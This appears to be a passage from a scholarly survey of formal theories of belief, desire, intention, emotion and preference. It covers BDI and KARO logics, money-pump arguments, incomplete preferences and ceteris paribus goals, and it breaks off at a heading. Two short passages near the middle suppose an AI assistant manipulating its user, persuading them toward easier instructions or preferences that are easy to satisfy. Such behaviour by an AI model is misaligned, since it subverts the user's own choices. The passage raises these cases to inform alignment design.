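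In one of Broersen and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and knows that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. She is obliged not to spend too much, but wants a good hotel. She believes that keeping to the limit means combining an expensive flight with a cheap hotel, or a cheap flight with a good one. If she is social, she adds the obligation first, concludes that the hotel must be cheap, and can no longer add her desire. If she is selfish, she adds the good hotel first, and they report that the obligation drops out. That result requires another belief, that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Without it, nothing in the set contradicts the obligation, so under their definition she would add it too, and conclude that she can have the expensive flight and the good hotel without spending too much.

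The agent works out a whole set of conclusions before committing itself because a decision can create new obligations. In an example from Frank Dignum and colleagues, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides to let Bob down, he must warn him. This duty doesn't exist until Al makes that decision, but he should take it into account when deciding.

Adding a fourth component raises the number of combinations that can conflict from seven to fifteen, counting conflicts within a single component. Ranking whole components is also crude, since a social agent's most trivial obligation then overrides its strongest desire. A looser ranking can leave the agent with several possible sets of conclusions and no rule for choosing one. Broersen and colleagues list six strategies, including picking at random and picking the set that satisfies more desires, and say that all of them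 have drawbacks. Obligations show where a motive came from, which Doyle's six attitudes do not, but an agent still needs something like his preferences to weigh motives one by one.

### Abilities and emotions

An intention is of little use to an agent that cannot carry it out. KARO, a logic of knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, adds terms for what an agent can do. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention, describes how KARO builds an intention from simpler parts. An agent has the ability to do an action if it is capable of doing it, and the opportunity if circumstances allow the action. If Nora knows how to bake but has no oven, she has the ability to bake but not the opportunity. She "can" achieve a result by an action if she knows that she has both the ability and the opportunity and that the action can produce the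 result. A goal is a condition that she desires, that is not yet true, and that some sequence of her actions could bring about. She has a possible intention if she can achieve a result by some action and knows that the result is one of her goals. She becomes committed to the action when she puts it on her agenda.

The six attitudes can represent Nora's belief that she can bake, but not her actual ability to bake. This omission is a gap in the theory of the agent more than in the list of attitudes, because an ability is not directed at a proposition. A designer still needs to represent abilities to predict which intentions will succeed.

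Meyer also used KARO to describe emotions, following a theory by the psychologists Keith Oatley and Jennifer Jenkins. They hold that happiness results when the subgoals of a plan are being achieved, and sadness when they are not. Anger comes from being unable to carry out a plan and makes the agent try harder. Fear comes from a threat to something the agent wants to maintain, and makes it deal with the threat before going on. The condition that triggers sadness is:

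I(π, φ) ∧ Com(π) ∧ B([α]ψ) → [α]((B¬ψ ∧ Com(π\α)) → sad(π\α, φ))

Here π is a plan for achieving φ, α is the first part of the plan, and π\α is the rest. I stands for possible intention, Com for commitment, and B for belief, and [α] means "after doing α". Suppose Nora plans to get bread by walking to the shop and buying a loaf, and she believes the shop will be open when she arrives. If she walks there, finds it shut, and is still committed to buying the loaf, she is sad about the rest of her plan.

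Apart from the word "sad", the formula contains only beliefs, intentions, commitments and actions. Describing what triggers sadness therefore requires no new attitude, which supports a short list of attitudes. But the formula leaves out what sadness does to the agent, and in Oatley and Jenkins's theory some emotions matter because they change what the agent does next. In Doyle's framework, an effect such as trying harder would have to go into the agent's procedure for acting.

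Triggering an emotion is also different from experiencing it. Carole Adam, who formalised a theory of 22 emotions, first defined joy as believing that something one desires is true. Her logic also implied that agents are aware of all their emotions. Meyer and colleagues object that an agent may not notice that an emotion has been triggered.

Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber define regret as desiring that something were not so while knowing that one could have prevented it. Representing regret therefore requires a way to describe choices the agent did not make. Doyle's simplified propositions, which describe single instants, do not provide one.

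KARO also has the problem of logical omniscience, which in its case affects desire as well as knowledge and belief. Its operators for all three use sets of accessible worlds, so an agent desires everything that follows logically from what it desires. For example, an agent that wants to recover from a fever would also want to have had a fever, because recovering from one implies having had it.

### The vocabulary of common sense

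Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon, of the University of Southern California, decided which concepts to formalise by studying the ones people use. *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology* (Hobbs and Gordon, 2005) describes how Gordon collected 372 strategies from ten fields, including politics, warfare and personal relationships, and sorted the concepts needed to state them into 48 areas. Thirty of these areas, with 635 concepts, concerned the mind. A study of English expressions then produced a list of 528 concepts that a formal theory should cover. Their finished book, *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, contains about 1,400 axioms in 29 theories of psychology and 16 background theories.

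The axioms describe how people believe they think, which may differ from how they actually think. A machine needs this everyday theory to understand what people say about one another, even where the theory is wrong about the brain.

Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, found 27 concepts for types of goal and can define them all with the machinery they already have, so a large vocabulary does not show that a mind needs hundreds of basic attitudes. Curiosity, for example, involves a goal of knowing something. Other concepts depend on how attitudes cause actions. Trying to achieve a goal means carrying out a subgoal because it is a subgoal. If Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery shop without knowing that Chris is there, the drive helps to bring about the meeting, but Pat was not trying to meet Chris. Succeeding requires that the attempt cause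 the result. A student who studies, gets zero in the final exam, and passes because the professor gives everyone an A in protest has neither succeeded nor failed. A list of someone's attitudes at a given moment can't capture these distinctions because it does not record what caused what.

Memory is a larger addition. Hobbs and Gordon divide the mind into a focus of attention and a memory, and give each concept in memory a degree of accessibility. A person can't retrieve a concept whose accessibility is below a certain threshold, though thinking of something associated with it may make it accessible again. For example, Nora may believe that the shop shuts at six and still set out at seven because she didn't think of the closing time. If her mental state were just a set of beliefs, including this belief would leave her mistake unexplained, and leaving it out would make being reminded the same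 as learning something new. The division also helps with the problem of logical omniscience. Someone who believes p and has it in focus, and also believes that p implies q, will normally, but not always, come to believe q.

These axioms depend on many others. On the web page *Encoding Commonsense Knowledge*, Hobbs explains that the theories of the mind used so many concepts from outside psychology that he and Gordon went back to write axioms for sets, scales, change, causality and time. Many of their rules hold only in normal cases, and include a condition, written "etc", that covers possible exceptions. A program using these rules needs a separate method to decide when to assume that condition.

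Hobbs and Gordon also constrain some concepts without defining them, including thriving, the top-level goal in their theory. Every agent has this goal, and all its other goals come from its beliefs about what will make it thrive. They leave "thriving" undefined because cultures and individuals differ on what it is, and because a soldier may believe that he thrives best by dying for his country. This is convenient formally, but a goal that fits any behaviour cannot explain why someone behaves in one way and not another. That explanation has to rest on the agent's beliefs about thriving, and the theory does not cover where those beliefs come from.

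In the chapter *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, Gordon and Hobbs (2017) distinguish coverage, the range of concepts a theory includes, from competency, its ability to solve problems automatically. They think researchers have usually pursued competency and left coverage to others. Their own figures are evidence of coverage, but the number of axioms does not show how well a program could reason with them.

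Recent designs also extend the short list of belief, desire and intention. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) keeps these three attitudes and adds goals, plans, justifications and times. The ontology is meant to support 18 kinds of question, such as which beliefs motivated a desire and when an agent held an intention. Most of these additions connect attitudes to one another or to their history.

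### Resistance to changing one's mind

Two people may have the same attitudes today even though one is much harder to persuade. Doyle's 1988 framework allowed for this by ranking an agent's possible next states by how close they are to its present one. The ranking shows which of two changes is bigger, but not why or by how much. Doyle later looked to mechanics for an answer. In *Extending Mechanics to Minds*, he suggests that psychology missed out on the mathematics of force partly because Descartes had described the mind as a substance with no physical position, so the new mechanics could not describe its motion. Modern axioms for mechanics, however, do not require positions to be points in physical space.

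*Mechanics and Mental Change* (Doyle 2013) applies the theory to a reason maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for its conclusions. One reason might be that Sasha can fly if Sasha is a bird and the system does not believe that Sasha cannot fly. The system's basic reasons are its mass and its conclusions are its position. Velocity is the change in its conclusions from one moment to the next, and a force changes the mass or the velocity. If the system does not immediately undo what it has just done, the work in a step of reasoning is the total number of basic reasons and conclusions that change.

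Suppose the system learns that Sasha cannot fly. It adds one basic reason, gains the conclusion that Sasha cannot fly and loses the conclusion that Sasha can, for three units of work. If ten other conclusions depend on the belief that Sasha can fly and have no other support, it loses those too, for a total of thirteen units. The same news takes more work for a reasoner who has built more on the old belief. The six attitudes alone do not determine this number, because it depends on how the conclusions support one another.

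The measure gives every change the same weight, so abandoning a religion could count for no more than correcting a date. It also leaves out the effort of searching for inferences or choosing between them, unless the system does this through reasoning steps of its own. Doyle acknowledges that the theory needs much more mathematical work before it can match the power of ordinary mechanics.

The mechanical terms also fit everyday speech less well than they first appear to. In physics, a heavier body needs more force for the same change in velocity. In Doyle's example, momentum is a pair consisting of mass and velocity, not their product, so having more basic reasons makes a given change harder only if more reasons or conclusions have to change along the way. Inertia also differs from its everyday sense. A moving body with no force on it keeps moving, and the corresponding reasoner would keep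 repeating its last change, adopting a conclusion, dropping it and adopting it again. To make the reasoner settle, the model includes a second force that acts like friction and cancels the velocity after each step. This friction produces the tendency to stay where one is, which people call mental inertia.

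## Preferences as orderings

In Doyle's account, a state of mind can hold many separate preferences, each comparing a few propositions. Decision theory starts with a single ranking that covers every comparison the agent could face. This ranking is again a reflexive and transitive preference order, where A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B. Nora strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, and she is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which a complete order cannot have.

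Doyle (1992) points out in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* that a complete order guarantees at least one best option in any finite set of alternatives. It also guarantees a utility function, which for a finite set can assign each option the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If Nora ranks cycling above walking and walking above the bus, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1. Only their order is meaningful, just as, in Doyle's comparison, the tenth smallest person in a room need not be twice as tall as the fifth. If Nora's ranking doesn't compare the bus with the other two, the same method gives cycling 2, walking 1 and the bus 1. These numbers would wrongly imply that she is indifferent between walking and the bus, and that she prefers cycling to the bus.

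### What the representation theorems prove

Averaging utilities over uncertain outcomes requires more than an order. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else the agent's preferences must satisfy. Their options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome, and they need four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
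- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a chance p of X and otherwise Z is better than the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

Independence means that if Nora prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. Someone violates it if they like gaining a penny but would not accept even the tiniest risk of death for one.

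The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. Only the zero and unit of u are arbitrary.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. If Nora prefers a bet that pays £10 if the shop is open to one that pays £10 if it rains, she must think the shop is more likely to be open than it is to rain, because the prize is the same. Enough comparisons of this kind determine a single probability measure, but her preferences must be complete and detailed enough to order a continuum of possibilities. If an agent's preferences have gaps, many utility functions and probability measures fit them, and these disagree about whatever the agent has not ranked.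 Doyle therefore describes completeness as an assumption of uniqueness.

### Whether the utilities are in the mind

By these theorems, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility even if it calculates nothing. In Doyle's example, a traveller who copies a better-informed companion may make the best choice every time without comparing any alternatives. Jeremy Bentham had defined utility as pleasure minus pain, but explaining everyday actions this way required some very unusual pleasures and pains, so Vilfredo Pareto and later economists kept the mathematics of utility without the psychological account.

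For a behaviourist, a preference is only a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a utility function is a compact description of such dispositions. But even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, and many utility functions can fit the same choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by valuing apples more than oranges. Another assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but the second can't be used to predict what the person will buy tomorrow.

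A mentalist takes preferences to be states of mind that lie behind choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) suggests that a preference is a disposition to form a psychologically real ranking of two options when comparing them. A mind need not store every ranking, just as a calculator need not store every sum. On this view, Nora can pick up the wrong loaf while preferring the other one, which the behaviourist can describe only by adding random error to the model.

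The theorems are compatible with both views, so the choice between them must depend on the concept's purpose. A summary of choices may be enough to predict behaviour, but someone who wants to know what an agent would prefer in unfamiliar circumstances needs to know what produces the choices. Anyone can inspect a machine's ranking if its designer wrote it into the program, but researchers who infer preferences from a language model's answers face the same ambiguity as the behaviourist.

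The two views also differ on completeness. If preferences are only choices, completeness seems to hold automatically, since the agent always does something. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) grants that this is a common defence of the axiom, but argues that a theory of people's tastes, rather than of consistent choice, should allow for indecision.

### How a gap differs from a tie

If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it, but if the agent has a preferential gap between them, it may not. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Nora prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't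 change that, although she certainly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If she had been indifferent between the egg and the album, transitivity would have required her to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete by definition but not always transitive. The egg with a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg alone. Transitivity would then imply that the egg with a dollar is not preferred to the egg alone, which is false.

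The improvement test also depends on transitivity. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. For her, three lumps are an improvement on one but still not better than two. This is the same pattern as with the egg, although she may simply be indifferent between amounts she cannot tell apart. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions of rationality under which such tests reveal incompleteness.

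Doyle's orders also leave out pairs that the agent has never compared. Gustafsson counts such a pair as a gap only if the agent, after comparing the two options, would rank neither at least as high as the other. If Nora has not yet compared the egg and the album, a machine that asks her to choose may get an answer, but if she has compared them and still can't rank them, asking again is unlikely to help.

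Real preferences do seem to be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) adds evidence that people's stated preferences change over short periods and systematically with how the options are presented. Random error would not explain the systematic changes.

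### Choosing when the order has gaps

If an agent's preferences have gaps, many utility functions may agree with all the comparisons it does make. Doyle's 1988 definition of rational action uses the whole set. An action a is rational only if

EU(a; u, p) ≥ EU(a′; u′, p′)

for every other action a′ and every choice of compatible utility functions u, u′ and probability measures p, p′.

Suppose Nora wants bread. Baking is certain to give her a home-made loaf, while walking to the shop gives her a bought loaf with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. She prefers either loaf to nothing but cannot rank the two loaves. Let getting nothing have utility 0. One utility function compatible with her preferences, u₁, gives the home-made loaf 10 and the bought loaf 6. Another, u₂, gives them 5 and 10. She could also make flatbread, which is certain to work and has utility 7 under both functions.

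| Action | Expected utility with u₁ | Expected utility with u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Bake | 10 | 5 |
| Walk to the shop | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Make flatbread | 7 | 7 |

If we set the flatbread aside for now, neither of Nora's two reasonable options is rational by Doyle's definition. Baking fails because its 5 is less than walking's 9, and walking fails because its 5.4 is less than baking's 10. Doyle recognised that his condition was very strong and could leave no action rational. He proposed that the agent adopt temporary preferences or likelihoods so that it can act.

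Even without gaps, the formula is flawed because it compares one action's utility on one function with another action's utility on a different function. Suppose Nora settles on u₁. Doubling all its values produces a function that represents the same preferences but gives walking 10.8, which exceeds baking's original 10. Baking then fails the test, even though both functions rank it well above walking. Using the same function on both sides of the comparison removes this flaw, but in the original case it still leaves Nora with no rational action, because u₁ favours baking and u₂ favours walking.

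A weaker rule permits any action that is best on at least one compatible function. Nora may then bake or walk, but may not make flatbread, which is best on neither function. A still weaker rule permits any action unless she prefers a particular alternative to it, meaning that every compatible function ranks that alternative higher. Flatbread is then permissible, since baking beats it only on u₁ and walking only on u₂. This rule seems better for someone whose preferences really have a gap, because a safe compromise is a sensible response to being torn.

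Neither rule determines which permissible action Nora should take. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes the economist Truman Bewley's inertia condition, under which an agent leaves a default only for something she prefers to it. This gives a definite answer when there is one alternative to the default. If Nora always bakes, she should bake. The drawback is that the answer depends on which action happens to be her default.

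Counting one option as at least as good as another whenever some compatible function ranks it at least as high restores completeness but loses transitivity. Suppose a slightly burnt home-made loaf is worth 9 on u₁ and 4 on u₂. It would count as at least as good as flatbread (by u₁), and flatbread as at least as good as a perfect home-made loaf (by u₂), but the burnt loaf is worse than the perfect one on both. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) discusses the same trade-off where the uncertainty concerns probabilities. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither property, only that no chain of "at least as good as" leads from one option to another that is strictly preferred to it. He proposes a choice rule that always leaves something to choose exactly when this condition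 holds.

Sets of utility functions can also imply strange preferences about risk. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, treats scuba diving and a safari as holidays that are impossible to compare. Suppose one utility function gives diving 10 and the safari 0, the other reverses these values, and both give a city break 4. A coin toss between diving and the safari has expected utility 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to the city break, even though she prefers neither diving nor the safari to the city break. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, the Independence axiom conflicts with the principle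 that preferring one gamble to another requires preferring some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

### The money pump for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, which leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening story, a candidate for a job prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, after which the candidate holds the original contract and has lost $60. Gustafsson argues that gaps also lead to such losses, even for an agent who knows every offer in advance. The main premises, applied to Nora, who owns the egg and has a gap between it and the album, are:

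1. Small losses do not close the gap. She cannot rank the egg less a dollar or two against the album, or the album less a dollar against the egg.
2. It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, if one knew all the offers beforehand.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still within reach, and not on those the agent has already refused.
4. If a series of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
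5. Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
6. A rational agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account.

Nora may swap her egg for the album, and then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. If she accepts both offers, she has paid a dollar for her own egg. This is irrational by premise 2, so one of the swaps is irrational by premise 4. Premise 3 rules out the second swap, because by then she can no longer have the egg without paying the dollar, and she does not prefer keeping the album to paying. The first swap is therefore irrational, and by premise 5 it would be irrational even if she then refused the second. This supports a general rule of precaution, that she should avoid getting into a later choice that might leave her worse off and cannot lead to anything she prefers to what she has now.

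That rule protects her from the two offers, but Gustafsson has a longer series that exploits it. A trader makes four offers, and the dealing stops as soon as Nora accepts one:

- She pays a dollar and keeps the egg.
- She pays two dollars and keeps the egg.
- She swaps the egg for the album.
- She swaps the egg for the album less a dollar.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Backward reasoning starts at the last offer, where she might go either way. If she refuses the third, she might end up with the album less a dollar and could not get anything she prefers to the album, so by precaution she should take the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and again she might go either way. If she refuses the first, she might end up with the egg less two dollars and could not get anything she prefers to the egg less one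 dollar, so by precaution she should pay the dollar. She then pays for an egg she could have kept for free, which Gustafsson attributes to the gap in her preferences.

Thornley rejects premise 3. An agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If Nora has refused the album, she will not accept the album less a dollar, so she can refuse all four offers and keep her egg. The policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. Suppose the policy ruled out one option as worse than something she had refused, and left only an option that was worse still. By transitivity, both would be worse than what she had refused. She would have foreseen this and would not have refused the earlier option.

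Gustafsson defends premise 3 by arguing that refused options are sunk costs. Once the egg at full value is gone, he argues, it should not matter that Nora could have had it. This is a strong objection to sticking to a plan that she now prefers to abandon. It is weaker against Thornley's policy, which applies only where her preferences leave the choice open. In those cases, choosing in a way that avoids a sure loss seems better than choosing at random.

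Critics of Thornley object that an agent following this policy ends up behaving as if it had complete preferences. After giving up the egg for the album, Nora reliably chooses the album over the egg less a dollar, so to an observer she prefers it. But she has filled only one gap, and only for this series of trades. She will behave like an agent with complete preferences in general only once she has turned down a wide enough range of options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formally defines a rule for choosing over time that protects agents with gaps in their preferences from certain losses. A comment on the paper raises a similar objection, suggesting that the rule merely picks a plan at the start, after which the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Whether this counts as completeness depends on the earlier dispute. For a behaviourist it does, at least while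 the plan lasts, though a mentalist can point out that the same agent might choose the other way if it started again.

The argument was important in AI safety because many writers had cited "coherence theorems" to show that any sufficiently advanced system would maximise expected utility, since otherwise it would pursue strategies worse than others available to it. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about such losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they need premises like Gustafsson's, and his arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness. A designer can therefore leave gaps in a machine's preferences without making it exploitable, as long as the machine keeps track of the options it has refused.

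There may be good reasons to design an agent that leaves some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that receives more reward for some instructions than for others. If it ranks every possible future, it has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier instructions. It would have no such incentive if it didn't rank futures with different instructions against each other, and it could still rank the ways of carrying out each instruction. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

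### Preferences that form in conversation

The theory so far takes an agent's preferences as given. Doyle and the philosopher Richmond Thomason imagined a client, Aethelred, who tells a financial planner, "I want to retire at age 60." He feels restless at work, worries about his health and has become more cautious with money. The planner describes several ways to retire at 60, and he dislikes them all. When asked why he chose that age, he finds that he has no very good reason, and that he has much stronger reasons to keep his salary and benefits. The planner adds that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. Aethelred decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

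A decision theorist could say that the man's basic preferences never changed. He wanted contentment all along, and learning about other retirees made him think retiring was less likely to bring it. This explains part of the conversation, but not why he came to give his salary more weight or why he had announced a goal he could not defend.

Another possibility is that he had gaps in his preferences and filled them. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) models learning as a sequence of orders. Each new order keeps every earlier comparison and adds more, until the order is complete after finitely many steps. If someone prefers retiring at 65 to retiring at 70 and has not ranked 60, the process could put 60 first, last or in between, but could never reverse the original preference. Aethelred did reverse a preference, since he arrived wanting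 to retire at 60 and left preferring to carry on. Doyle's framework can record this reversal, but the record does not show whether it was an improvement.

### The case against preference as the basic notion

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such cases show that preferences come from something deeper. They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without including the reasons. The word can also mean a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgement. Aethelred may like the thought of retiring while judging that he should not. In their three-stage model of human decisions, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides using the resulting order, which may have gaps. Aethelred's standards might include leisure, health and income, and the planner's questions mostly affect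 how he weighs them.

Defenders of utility can reply that leisure, health and income could be inputs to a single utility function, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes the values can always be traded off, and that the weights do not record the reasons for a trade-off. Using a set of utility functions answers the first objection, because it can leave some options unranked against each other. It does not answer the second, and someone would need those reasons to predict Aethelred's view of an option he has never considered. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own model still produces an ordering before the person decides. Their argument therefore counts against treating preferences as the starting point of a theory of mind, but preferences can still be the result of deliberation.

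One response is to correct people's preferences for bias, addiction or ignorance before relying on them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that each correction requires judging which preferences are distorted, and that a ranking cannot supply this judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also questions what researchers learn when they train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this point, explaining that the people comparing answers mostly judge whether the answers meet some standard, such as helpfulness. That differs from what the eventual user prefers, so it is a mistake to treat the comparisons as the user's own preference ordering.

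Other recent work focuses on how preferences change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and static, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that a wide range of methods assume a single objective keeps its authority over time. Preference orderings don't require this assumption, since a theorist can give an agent a different order at each moment. But a machine advising Aethelred would have to know which order to serve. If it served the one he arrived with, it would arrange a retirement he would come to regret, and if it served whatever order he ended up with, it could succeed by talking him into preferences that were easy to satisfy. The planner in the story neither compelled nor brainwashed him. To require the same of a machine, a designer needs a standard for how preferences may change as well as a description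 of what they are.

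## Goals and general preferences

Aethelred gave his financial adviser a goal, to retire at 60, instead of ranking all the lives he might lead. Designers of planning programs have usually specified what they want in the same way. These programs, called planners, search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets a given condition, the goal. A goal takes one line to write and is easy to check. A full preference order is rarely practical, because even a few dozen yes-or-no facts produce too many outcomes to rank one by one. Researchers have therefore looked for intermediate kinds of statements that a person can easily make and that still constrain the order.

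### What a goal leaves out

A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't, but doesn't rank the outcomes within either group. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, illustrate this with a hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas involve a long wait, poor fruit or a fall on the peel, and many of these are worse than many outcomes without bananas. A planner that considers only the goal treats every outcome with bananas as a success. If no plan will produce bananas, the planner has no basis for choosing what to try instead. Designers often added scores for comparing plans, but without an account of what the scores meant, nobody could tell how well the scores worked.

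A goal also combines two attitudes. An agent that adopts a goal usually finds the condition desirable and commits itself to pursuing it. Nora may find a tidy garden desirable without committing herself to tidying it. Wellman and Doyle set commitment aside and defined only desirability.

It is too strong to define a condition as desirable only if every outcome with it is at least as good as every outcome without it. The monkey's bananas already fail this test, and combining two such conditions creates a further problem. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, use jobs as an example. If every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours, then a well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short hours must be equally good. Doyle, Shoham and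 Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved more generally that under this definition an agent with several independent desires can distinguish only between satisfying all of them, some of them and none of them, so an agent who wants both money and free time cannot consistently express a preference for one over the other.

### Holding everything else equal

Wellman and Doyle's solution was to compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect, a condition known by the Latin phrase *ceteris paribus*. To make "every other respect" exact, they describe each outcome by a list of attributes. They call such a description a framing, and require that different outcomes always get different lists. Let γ be a proposition that appears as one of the attributes, and let β stand for the values of all the others. Then:

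γ is a goal in the framing if and only if (γ, β) ≿ (¬γ, β) for every β for which both combinations are possible outcomes.

A goal γ is strict if ¬γ is not also a goal, which means that having γ is strictly better for at least one β. The other attributes can make a goal irrelevant but never undesirable.

This definition solves the problem with the jobs. High pay and short hours can both be goals without implying that a well-paid job with long hours is better or worse than a badly paid one with short hours. The goals imply that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and has the same remaining attributes. The resulting preference order has many gaps, which a designer can fill later by adding particular comparisons. But the definition doesn't guarantee that pursuing a goal is wise, because actions that achieve a goal usually change other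 things too and can leave the agent worse off.

Whether something is a goal may also depend on the framing. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who would rather be out of the rain than in it, prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain, and prefers not to wear one otherwise. The person also prefers that their dog has no fleas. The natural framing has one attribute each for being in the rain, wearing a raincoat, and the dog having fleas. Under this framing, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the person's preference between them depends on whether they are in the rain.

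Now keep the attributes for the raincoat and the dog, but replace the one for being in the rain with two others, "raincoat on and not in the rain" and "raincoat off and not in the rain". Leaving out the dog, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Raincoat on | Raincoat on and not in the rain | Raincoat off and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | yes | no | no |
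| In the rain without one | no | no | no |
| Out of the rain with a raincoat | yes | yes | no |
| Out of the rain without one | no | no | yes |

To test whether wearing a raincoat is a goal, we compare outcomes that differ in the first attribute and agree in the other two. Only the first two rows form such a pair. It is raining in both, and the raincoat is better in the rain, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal. If the two new attributes were about being in the rain instead, the only comparable pair would be the two outcomes out of the rain, and *not* wearing a raincoat would be a goal, even though the person's preferences are the same.

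This is a serious weakness in a definition of desire, because a programmer who chooses the attributes could determine what the agent wants without noticing. The weakness is limited, however, because if every combination of attribute values is possible, as in the natural framing, any goal in that framing is a goal in all framings. There are also better ways to express what the person wants, such as building the condition into the goal ("if I am in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), restricting the comparison to outcomes in the rain, or looking for the underlying aim, which is presumably to stay dry.

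### Why part of a goal may not be a goal

Many planners break a goal into smaller ones. Given the goal "p and q", they pursue p and q separately, and given "p or q", they pick one to pursue. Wellman and Doyle showed that the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves.

A hiker would most like to carry both a tent and its poles. Carrying neither is second best, because either one alone is mostly useless weight. Carrying only the tent is third, and carrying only the poles is worst. "Tent and poles" is a goal because having both is better than each of the three alternatives. The tent is not a goal by itself, because carrying it makes things worse if there are no poles, and the same is true of the poles if there is no tent. A planner that packs the tent and then finds the poles missing has left the hiker worse off than if it had done nothing.

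Alternatives are similar. A guest may prefer having just tea or just coffee to having both, and having both to having neither. "Tea or coffee" is then a goal, but tea is not, because the guest doesn't want tea if there is already coffee. A robot that has adopted tea as its goal might keep making it after someone else has brought coffee.

Breaking up goals is still useful, and Wellman and Doyle don't reject it, but they argue that a planner doing so either risks acting against its user's preferences or makes an additional assumption about them. The assumption is often harmless, and a designer can check it. For example, a planner could find out whether a joint goal is fully achievable before working on any part of it. Combining goals is safer. Doyle and colleagues proved that if two desires concern separate facts, wanting each of them implies wanting both and wanting at least one.

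### Comparing any two conditions

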